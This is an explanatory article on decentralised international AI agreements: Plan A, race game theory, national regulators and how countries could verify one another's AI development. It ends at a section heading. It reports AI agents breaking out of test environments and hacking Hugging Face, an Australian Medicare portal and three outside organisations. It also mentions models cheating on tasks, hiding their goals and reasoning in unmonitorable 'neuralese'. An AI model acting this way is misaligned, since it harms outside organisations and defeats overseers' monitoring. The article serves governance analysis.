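# International AI agreements in which each country regulates its own industry and shows the others what it is doing

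## What kind of agreement is this, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Under a decentralised AI agreement, each country regulates its own AI companies, and no common body issues binding orders to them. The host country, which has legal power over a given company or data centre, licenses the work and polices it through its own regulator. The other members can see how that work proceeds, and if one of them thinks a project is dangerous, it bargains with the host government over that project. In the rare dispute where bargaining fails and a government fears for its survival or independence, members can use a last-resort penalty, which would also seriously harm the country imposing it.

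The alternative is a global authority, a single international body with the power to permit, forbid or itself run advanced AI projects. Cold War arms control was closer to the decentralised design, because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept command of their own missiles and let the other side's inspectors count them. But a missile treaty can set a warhead limit in advance, whereas nobody can list today the training methods that will look dangerous in 2031, so the members of an AI agreement would have to keep deciding which methods are too dangerous.

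The fullest version of the idea is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published in July 2026. It is better known by its subtitle, Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers and a former OpenAI researcher, explained it later that month in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His model for the day-to-day work is the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs kept in constant contact even though the two governments distrusted each other and Soviet spies were watching the Manhattan Project. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to be on the phone to one another almost all the time.

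### Chips, training and serving

Compute is the computing power behind AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Companies use it for training and serving. Training makes or improves a model by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model for its users. Kokotajlo roughly estimates that the leading companies put perhaps half of their budget into research and training. An agreement to slow AI down would mainly restrict that half and leave customers of existing models largely unaffected. The two uses can overlap, though, because running a finished model to write code for the next training run technically counts as serving but also speeds up training.

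Because advanced AI needs so many chips, companies gather them in very large data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes sites the size of small cities that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, an estimate by his own team that he called a bit uncertain.

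Chips also come from only a few companies. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia and Huawei among the few designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few manufacturers. The blog's later defence of the plan, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, argues that a government would find chip factories easier to regulate than the factories that make Xanax, a common tranquilliser, because there are fewer of them and larger firms own them. That seems right for a government regulating its own industry, but it leaves open whether a country would let a rival's inspectors into its factories.

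A country can estimate how much AI development is going on in another country by counting buildings, power lines and shipments of chips. Finding out what the chips are computing requires access to the data centre itself. Physical counts also miss better training methods, which researchers can carry in their heads and which cannot be undiscovered. AI development is therefore only partly visible, and most of the mechanisms in a decentralised agreement exist to make more of it visible.

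### The race problem

These governments have reasons to want AI development to go more slowly. Kokotajlo ranks five dangers, starting with the gravest: humans lose control of AI systems, a few people use them to gain control of everyone else, the shifting balance of power sets off a major war, most people lose their jobs, and terrorists or criminals misuse the technology. He thinks the first three would become much worse in an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that could follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. His median guess is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, though many researchers expect it later. Whatever the date, the race problem exists as long as governments believe that a lead in AI could be decisive.

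A government that shares some of these worries still has a reason to continue, because its rival might not stop. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Higher numbers are better, and country A's result comes first in each pair.

| | Country B slows | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Country A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer the top left corner, where both slow down. But slowing alone is the worst result, and neither country can see what the other will do. Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. Slowing then gives A an average of 4*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that both want to slow down can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will slow.

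Now suppose A moves first and B can see its choice. If A slows, B does better by slowing too (4 against 3). If A races, B does better by racing (2 against 0). A is in effect choosing between 4 and 2, so it slows. In this version of the problem, B's ability to see A's choice is almost enough to make both countries slow, and neither has to punish the other.

The problem is harder if each government would most like to win, so that racing against a country that has slowed is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then gives a better result whatever the other side does, and seeing that A has slowed does not by itself give B a reason to follow. The prospect of a response can still keep both countries to the bargain. If the numbers are monthly results over a year, a country that keeps the bargain gets 48. A country that cheats gets 5 a month until the other notices and starts racing too, and 2 a month after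 that, so cheating for *d* months brings 24 + 3*d*. Cheating is therefore better than keeping the bargain only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

That calculation assumes that the honest country can catch up once it notices the cheating, which might not be true in an intelligence explosion. If a two-month lead is enough to win for good, discovering the cheating in the third month is too late. The agreement therefore has to expose cheating before it produces a decisive lead, and it probably needs a stronger response than joining the race late. Slowing AI progress overall helps with both, because a decisive lead then takes longer to build.

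Kokotajlo has come to doubt that slowing alone is as bad as the zero in the table. He told 80,000 Hours that he largely accepts Richard Ngo's criticism that the scenario concedes too much when it has the United States wait for China before regulating. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese developers take many of their ideas from American ones through published work, leaks, and distillation (training one model on the answers of another), so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right and slowing alone is worth 1 instead of 0, then in the first version the confidence each side needs falls from two thirds to a half. But he offered this off the top of his head, and he assumes, without showing it, that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American companies.

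### Plan A

The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the AI race ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read it. The AI Futures Project describes Plan A, whose six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, as a recommendation and explicitly not a prediction. In its scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election, the next president makes a deal with China in 2029, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

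Kokotajlo summarizes the plan in four principles. The first is to buy time. Governments forbid intelligence explosions and let AI improve at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when AI systems are about as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession, and they maintain the pause until someone knows how to make stronger systems safe. Even with this slowdown, economic output in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33.

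Research transparency comes second. Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, while conversations between customers and finished models stay largely private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", which stay secret because anyone who copied them would have the model. He was the main advocate of disclosing that much. Some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough, and he would accept independent auditors if full publication proved politically impossible.

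The third principle, broad diffusion, follows mostly from the other two. If nobody may race ahead and everybody can see how AI systems are built, companies in several countries will reach similar capabilities, and no single company or state will be the only one with the strongest systems.

Reversibility comes last, and it addresses a danger that the plan itself creates. Data centres would keep multiplying while the agreement held, so if it collapsed, the race would restart with far more compute than before. Epoch AI, a research group cited in the interview's notes, estimates that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow about elevenfold in two years and more than a hundredfold in four. Even at one doubling a year, the cap that governments in the scenario adopt, it would grow sixteenfold in four years. The plan is meant to ensure that any compute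 built after the deal disappears if the deal does. It would do this by giving each side the means to destroy the other's newer chips, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo has some sympathy for a complete halt to AI development, and says he might switch to it if it proved more feasible and more stable. His main objection is that treaties end. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine and the last of them expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a pause breaks down and nothing has been learned during it, the world is back where it began, or worse off if chips have improved in the meantime.

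The decentralised model is a way of making decisions in which each country regulates its own industry, shows the others what it is doing and bargains with them. The pause at expert level and the date of 2040 are decisions that Kokotajlo and his colleagues hope governments would reach in this way, but members could also use it to agree on a faster schedule or a complete stop. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blogger complains that the plan is only half a deal because it covers inspecting and destroying compute at length but contains almost nothing about how governments would settle what to allow. Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately left it loose so that nations would handle disputes case by case. He added that he would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one.

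Membership is also loosely defined. The scenario starts with the United States and China, which consult other governments from the outset, and within a year or two most major countries belong to a body called the Consortium. Kokotajlo says that every country with a significant AI programme or a significant part of the chip supply chain needs to be a member, but admits that he and his co-authors "handwave" over how much power each would get. Astral Codex Ten describes the other members more bluntly, as observers who do not really vote.

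Kokotajlo and his coauthors' personal guesses at the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it range from 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do. The nearest thing to a trial is a series of about 100 tabletop exercises in which people played governments, companies and AI systems. Most began shortly before the automation of AI research and usually ended in a race to superintelligence. When the players did agree on a shutdown, it mostly came too late. Roughly ten exercises began with the United States and China already agreed in principle on something like Plan A, and those went much better on average, though some failed badly. In one, the players capped compute without monitoring what the chips were doing and made little progress on safety, and then a new administration lifted the restrictions. I would not treat the results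 as measurements, because starting with an agreement skips the hardest step and the people running the exercises already believed in the race problem.

### Where things stand

No agreement of this kind exists. AI companies treat their training methods as trade secrets, and the American and Chinese governments have only agreed to talk. Such an agreement became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI systems had cheated on tasks before, and had broken out of closed environments when told to, but that this time these behaviours came together in a real attack on another company. Hugging Face itself detected and disclosed the break-in. No foreign government had any agreed right to examine the test beforehand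 or the agents afterwards.

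## What would each national regulator do, and who would check it?

A decentralised agreement leaves nearly all the daily work to national regulators. Suppose a company wants to start a training run larger than any before it. It applies to its own country's regulator for a licence and submits its safety evidence: test results, a description of the training method, and perhaps a safety case, which is a written argument that the system will not cause a disaster in its planned use. The regulator's staff review the evidence, run their own tests, and either refuse the licence or grant it with conditions. If something goes wrong during training, the regulator orders the company and the data centre to stop. If the company lied or ignored a condition, the regulator fines it or takes away its licence.

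The regulator also turns agreements between governments into rules. In one scene of *AI 2040*, the Chinese president agrees to ban a training practice if the United States does the same, and the two leaders leave the details to "the respective regulators". Officials then have to define the practice broadly enough that a company cannot continue it under a new name, but narrowly enough that harmless research can continue.

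Some rules would take less skill to enforce. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that the United States could make AI companies spend 80% of their computing budget on serving customers and only 20% on research and training. He guesses this would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. An official could roughly check compliance by looking at what type of work each data centre does, without understanding any training method. But a company could still do something dangerous within its 20%, so the regulator would also need people who can judge training methods. Kokotajlo wants governments to start recruiting them now.

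### What today's regulators can do

No country has given a regulator all of these powers. The European Commission comes closest. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm have extra legal duties. They must try to break their own models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

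The table compares the Commission's powers with those in California, New York and China. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023, and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, enforces them.

| | Licence needed to train a model? | Safety evidence the regulator receives | Power to stop a model | Largest fine |
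|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | No, but developers must notify the Commission of very large models | Documents on demand, plus the Commission's own tests | Can restrict access to the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California (SB 53)** | No | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of some internal risk assessments | None | $1 million per violation |
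| **New York (RAISE Act)** | No | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **China** | No, but public services need a security assessment and a filing before launch | The company's assessment and test results | Can suspend a public service | Depends on which other law the company broke |

These laws mostly apply when a company offers a model to the public. China's rules expressly exclude research that a company keeps to itself, and the European law exempts research and development before a model goes on sale. An intelligence explosion, though, would take place inside a company, among models it had not released. California's law requires large developers to tell the state how they assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but the state cannot use that information to forbid anything. A host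 regulator in a decentralised agreement would have to step in much earlier. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a proposed American system that would do so, in which the government would license the hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release.

The fines are also small compared with what a company might gain by winning. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, and a single violation in California costs at most about ten minutes' revenue. The EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent since 2 December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. That percentage is more than twice the maximum for neglecting the safety of a frontier model.

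The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when its AI Office sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The recipients included Chinese companies. The office also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic, another American AI company, about tests in which its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office questioned the two companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

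KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. That was about four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* described plans for formal proceedings that month or in January. Lawyers still disagree about whether the law covers the incidents, since they happened during testing. The Commission argues that a company can fail to assess its risks properly while doing internal research. That reading seems sensible, but a regulator overseeing a fast-moving training run could not wait months to learn whether it had jurisdiction.

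Both companies are American, so under a decentralised agreement the United States would be their host country and the Commission would be a foreign regulator with a complaint. The Commission has leverage over them because they want to sell in Europe, but using it could cause trouble with the US government, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

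The US government has relied on promises and sudden interventions. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration, which had treated AI licensing as a terrible idea, used export controls to stop the deployment of Claude because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. He finds this encouraging because it shows that a government can change course quickly. But a foreign government could hardly rely on such orders, because it could not know when the next one would come.

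### Leniency and error

A national regulator can fail because it does not want to hold back its own industry, or because it honestly misjudges a dangerous project.

Competition in AI gives every government a motive to be lenient. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough. A government that depends on those companies for economic growth or military strength is under much the same pressure. It can weaken regulation without repealing any law, by leaving jobs at the regulator unfilled or letting officials approve test results that nobody has read. Outsiders can detect much of this by counting the inspectors and asking whether the regulator has ever refused a licence.

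An honest mistake, in which regulators approve an AI system they wrongly believe is safe, is harder to see from outside. Kokotajlo thinks this is the most likely way for Plan A to fail once governments have adopted it. He is most worried about the early years, before regulators have gained experience and scientists have had time to study the problem. He says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that is more pessimistic than he is, similarly expect officials to approve systems that only appear to share their makers' goals, before anyone has built AI systems honest enough to help solve the problem.

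Having several regulators also creates more chances for a mistake, and a country with an excellent regulator could still suffer from another country's mistake. Suppose five countries host frontier companies, and each regulator has a 1% chance a year of approving a catastrophic project. The chance that at least one does so within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. These numbers are invented, and regulators that learned from one another would do better.

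Kokotajlo replies that regulators would not have to judge alone. Companies would publish their training logs, so rival companies, universities and nonprofits could look for flaws in a company's safety claims, and the regulator could read their arguments before deciding. He trusts this more than a handful of appointed auditors, whom a company or government might corrupt and who could not discuss what they saw with anyone else.

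Inspection by engineers from rival companies would probably work well against ordinary mistakes. For example, Anthropic's outside testing partner, Irregular, set up its tests wrongly and gave Claude a real internet connection when it should have been confined to a simulated network. Claude then got into three organisations by fairly simple means, such as guessing weak passwords, according to KultureGeek. A rival company's engineer who could see the test set-up might well have noticed the open connection.

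AI companies would have mixed motives for criticising their rivals in public. A company gains when its competitor loses a licence, but if both use the same training method, a ban on that method would hurt both. Publishing research makes shared methods more likely. American nuclear operators faced a similar situation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The operators take these inspections seriously but keep the reports confidential. AI companies might likewise criticise one another only in private.

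Outside reviewers also cannot find a fault that nobody knows how to detect. Kokotajlo himself warns that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, and that researchers cannot simply test for such failures. Suppose a regulator overlooks 20% of dangerous projects, and four outside groups, working independently, each overlook half. Only 1.25% of dangerous projects would then get past all five. But if one dangerous project in ten has a flaw that no existing test can reveal, about 11% would get past them, and adding four more groups would reduce that only to about 10%. Detecting the remaining flaws requires better science, which takes time.

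Timing also matters because outside scientists can improve a licensing decision only if they see the evidence before the regulator decides. A regulator could, for example, publish a company's safety case and wait a month for objections before allowing a large training run to start. The delay would do little harm if countries had agreed to slow down, but the practice would be hard to maintain if they were racing.

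Even a well-timed objection is only advice, and a regulator that wants its industry to win can ignore it. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that", but such a regulator could learn what is scary and still grant the licence. The agreement therefore needs somebody outside the country who can judge the regulator's work, and some way to penalise bad judgements.

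### How other fields check national regulators

Civil aviation divides regulatory work much as a decentralised AI agreement would. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country certifies its own aircraft, airlines and pilots, and other countries accept the certificates if they meet common minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets those standards, has run mandatory audits of national aviation authorities since 1999. Its auditors check whether each authority has adequate laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors do their work, but they do not inspect airliners themselves. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ground an airline, so any penalty has to come from other governments.

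Those penalties can work. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a serious safety concern in Thailand, where auditors had found that the aviation authority was not checking airlines properly before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped those airlines from opening American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its international airlines qualify for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

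ICAO's audits did not prevent the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from failing over the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had plenty of laws, staff and experience. But it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and it misjudged flight software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

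A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later, and the FAA the day after that. So foreign regulators were willing to overrule the country that had certified the aircraft, but they relied on its judgement until the second crash. A sufficiently dangerous AI system might leave no chance to learn from the first disaster.

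Money laundering is a closer match for the problem of leniency, because a country can profit by ignoring dirty money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, organises mutual evaluations, in which experts from other governments examine a country's laws and how well its banks, police and courts apply them. If a country has serious gaps, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring until it fixes them. Foreign banks and investors then treat the country as a riskier place to do business, which penalises it even though grey-listing carries no fine.

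That penalty can be severe. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that capital flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a listing. The data came from emerging and developing economies, so the effect on a rich country could be quite different. Governments respond by changing their laws. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules on paper, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many of them were much worse at putting the rules into practice.

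FATF has had less success with its most powerful member. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for failing to find out who really owned American companies, but FATF did not put the country on its grey list. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A grey list works only if others can take their business elsewhere, and few banks can do without the dollar.

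Nuclear safety has a much gentler system. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each member reports on its own safety arrangements every three years, and the other members ask questions about the report at a meeting in Vienna. The convention doesn't provide for inspections, the discussions are confidential, and a poor review carries no penalty. Japan took part for years while its nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japanese parliamentary investigators blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. It took the accident to make Japan create a more independent regulator, in 2012. Switzerland later proposed stricter design requirements for nuclear plants, but in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that is not legally binding.

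### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version for AI of the systems used in aviation and against money laundering, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. It would certify countries and leave them to license companies and models. Member countries would pass laws banning imports from uncertified countries if the goods contained AI or were made with its help. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries the specialised chips that AI needs.

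This is compatible with a decentralised agreement, because the international organisation would give no orders to companies and its members would impose the trade restrictions themselves. It would also address a problem that bargaining between a few large powers could easily miss. If the United States and China both regulated AI strictly, an AI company might move to a smaller country that promised not to regulate it. Under the trade restrictions, that country would risk losing its supply of chips and its customers abroad, which would probably be worth more to it than one company.

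The threat would be weaker against the United States or China, the two countries whose AI projects frighten others most. Other countries buy huge amounts of American AI services and Chinese manufactured goods, and a ban on everything made with AI's help would become more expensive as AI spread through the economy. FATF's treatment of the United States suggests that the certifying organisation might avoid confronting either country.

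Certification would also have to move much faster than in earlier systems. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 35-fold in the three years between two nuclear safety reviews, so a certificate based on last year's inspection might mean little. The organisation could station its own staff at each national regulator to read licensing decisions as officials made them. They might then catch individual bad decisions, which ICAO's audits of the FAA did not do. But if a country lost its certificate whenever the visiting staff disagreed with its regulator, those staff would in effect decide which projects could go ahead, and the system would begin to resemble a global authority.

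Military projects are another gap. Trager and his colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws in its sample, most clearly the EU's, frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often do not publish the rules they apply to those areas instead. A government could therefore have a strict civilian regulator and a valid certificate while its defence ministry ran the most dangerous project in the country.

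## What would countries show one another?

The members of a decentralised agreement would have to decide how much of their AI development to disclose. A government can object to a foreign project only if it knows the project exists, and it needs to see some of the evidence behind a foreign regulator's decision to judge it. The table sets out four levels of disclosure, from least to most revealing.

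| Level | Who sees it | How soon | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident notices** | Affected governments | Hours or days after the company discovers a problem | What went wrong, as far as the company understands it |
| **Safety reports** | Usually the public | Every few months, or when a new model comes out | Test results and precautions, in the company's own words |
| **Confidential access** | Foreign inspectors | During the work, or at the next visit | Training methods, test set-ups and raw records, which the inspectors must keep to themselves |
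| **Publication** | Everyone | As the work proceeds | Nearly everything that the company's own researchers can see |

Governments already exchange incident notices in other fields. In April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing about the Chernobyl accident until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that obliges members to warn one another at once about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. California and New York require safety reports from AI companies. A few companies have let outside testers see confidential material, but no frontier company publishes its training records as it works.

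### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

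TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the delay between the break-in and OpenAI's warning at 84 days. OpenAI discovered what its agent had done on 11 August, 54 days after the break-in, while reviewing old runs for misbehaviour. It then waited 30 days before emailing Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look into why the government's systems had missed the breach.

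A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, as New York's law does, would have brought the warning forward to 14 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI had nothing to report. The rule would also need a low threshold for reporting, since officials might not class a break-in as a serious incident if it exposed no personal data. Each government would need a contact point with somebody on duty, which could have saved Australia much of the time it lost in its own offices.

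Safety reports would have helped less. A report published in July could not have mentioned a break-in that OpenAI had not yet discovered. At best, it would have disclosed that the company tested agents without their usual safeguards and with access to real websites. An alert Australian official might then have asked what stopped the agents from attacking those sites.

A foreign inspector at OpenAI could have asked the same question before the test began. After that, it was probably too late to prevent the break-in, which seems to have taken about an hour. The inspector would then have had the same trouble as OpenAI's own staff, whose review covered billions of training and test runs. An exchange of inspectors between the United States and China also would not have placed an Australian inspector at OpenAI. A Chinese inspector who came across the log would have needed permission to warn Australia,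 so a confidential system should let inspectors alert the victims of an attack.

If OpenAI had published its logs, Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, could have searched them for its own web addresses and perhaps found the attack within days. But criminals could also have searched them and learned a working method of breaking into a server whose weakness Services Australia did not confirm until 15 September. Security researchers usually tell the owner about a weakness privately and publish the details after the owner has fixed it. A publication rule would need a similar exception, and somebody would have to spot the dangerous entries before they were published.

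### How Plan A would publish research

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, calls its version total research transparency. Data centres that serve customers stay mostly private, and only training data centres open their records. Companies still own and operate these sites, while American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to help make sure the logs are complete and true.

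Each training site has two stores of information. The sealed store holds the model weights, the internal signals a model produces as it works, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody, including the company's own researchers, can look inside it. The open store holds nearly everything else: the code, the model's architecture (its basic design), the methods researchers use to align it with their intentions, the instructions they give AI agents, and the reasoning those agents write down.

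Anybody can request material from the open store, but the connection out of the site carries only about one megabyte a second, so users bid for a share of it in a continuous auction. A copy of everything that leaves goes into a free public database. The plan predicts that this will make almost all training methods public immediately. Outsiders can also rent computing time inside the site and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's staff.

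The connection is too narrow for anyone to download all the logs. If a billion test runs each left a record of 100 kilobytes, sending them out would take more than three years. An Australian official looking for attacks on Medicare would have to send an AI system to search the open store and bring back a short report, and trust it to search properly.

The connection is limited to one megabyte a second to make the weights harder to steal. At that speed, a thief who had the whole connection could copy a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in under twelve days, because it takes up only one terabyte. Astral Codex Ten says that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, which is true only of a model that takes up 600 terabytes or more. The public database probably protects the weights better than the speed limit does, because a thief would have to disguise them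 as something else and leave a copy where everybody could examine it.

Under these rules, no company could release the weights of an advanced model for anyone to download, as some companies do with their models now. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own chips and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Training a model from the code alone takes far more compute. People everywhere could still use finished models through the serving data centres.

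Researchers disagree about how well outsiders could check a model without its weights. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that code and training data are easier to audit than weights, which are for now uninterpretable numbers. One reader answered that they would rather have the weights, because researchers have more tools for studying them. Another pointed out that companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that the code and data may not reveal what such a model has learned. Renting time on the model would help, but the internal signals that many researchers want to study would be in the sealed store.

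The project has also admitted that most of the training data would be sealed, and only AI systems could examine all of it. This weakens one of the plan's main promises, that publication would stop a company or a president from secretly training AI systems to be loyal to them. Somebody could plant such a loyalty through the training data, and the public would depend on AI inspectors to find it. Kokotajlo compared publication to the ingredient label on food when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, but this label would leave out most of the training data.

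### Publication or inspection

The main alternative to full publication is "filtered transparency," as the transparency plan calls it. Researchers work inside a secure site, American and Chinese auditors see enough to verify the agreement, and the public gets reports that both sides have approved and partly redacted. Governments and companies would find this easier to accept, so the case for full publication depends on how much the auditors would miss.

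Planned Obsolescence describes the frustrations of confidential access today. Its author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and had just spent months on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR sent the companies written questions and had to show in advance how each one was relevant to that risk. It could ask whether their models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said their models did not, but it could not ask them to describe their training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

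The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. When METR could consult more people, those people raised a series of considerations the group had not thought of. During another exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's defences and had to avoid revealing anything, even in meetings with their own manager.

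Inspectors with treaty rights would be in a stronger position, because they could demand raw records and a company's lawyers could not rewrite the answers. But they would still need to know what to look for, and they could not show a puzzling result to a specialist in another country who might recognise it. METR's experience is good evidence that secrecy makes inspectors worse at their job, but weaker evidence that everything has to be public, because a confidential network of several hundred experts might have supplied many of the same ideas.

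Publication would also be faster than periodic audits. If inspectors came every three months, a dangerous experiment would run for an average of six weeks before anyone from abroad saw it. Resident inspectors would be nearly as fast as publication.

Auditors would be easier to fool than the public, because a company that deals with the same auditors every day learns which records they read and which they skip. It could hide an illegal training run among legal experiments, or make it sound routine. The transparency plan argues that cheating in front of the public is much harder because nobody can predict what analyses outsiders will run. This seems right for projects that attract attention, but it is less convincing for the thousands of dull experiments that no outsider would have a reason to open. Regulators would need to pay somebody to look at a random sample of those.

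Publication would also give companies less reason to develop methods that make AI harder to monitor, an advantage that even excellent auditors could not provide. Most AI agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people catch them planning something harmful. A model that reasoned in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read, might be more capable, so each company has a motive to develop it before its competitors do. If companies could see and copy one another's methods, a company that developed neuralese would make its own models harder to monitor and gain almost no lead. Under confidential auditing, the company could still gain a useful lead, and it would also have a reason to persuade its auditors that neuralese was safe.

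Government auditors may share their government's interests, too. A president who wanted AI systems to obey him in a constitutional crisis would not be troubled by a report that went only to his own officials. Foreign auditors might notice, but they might be busy or not care. Published records would also help a court tell whether a regulator was persecuting a company or reasonably stopping something dangerous.

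Even so, the METR account expects that governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also favours broad public knowledge of how companies train AI, but expresses uncertainty about the radical version in Plan A.

### What publication would cost

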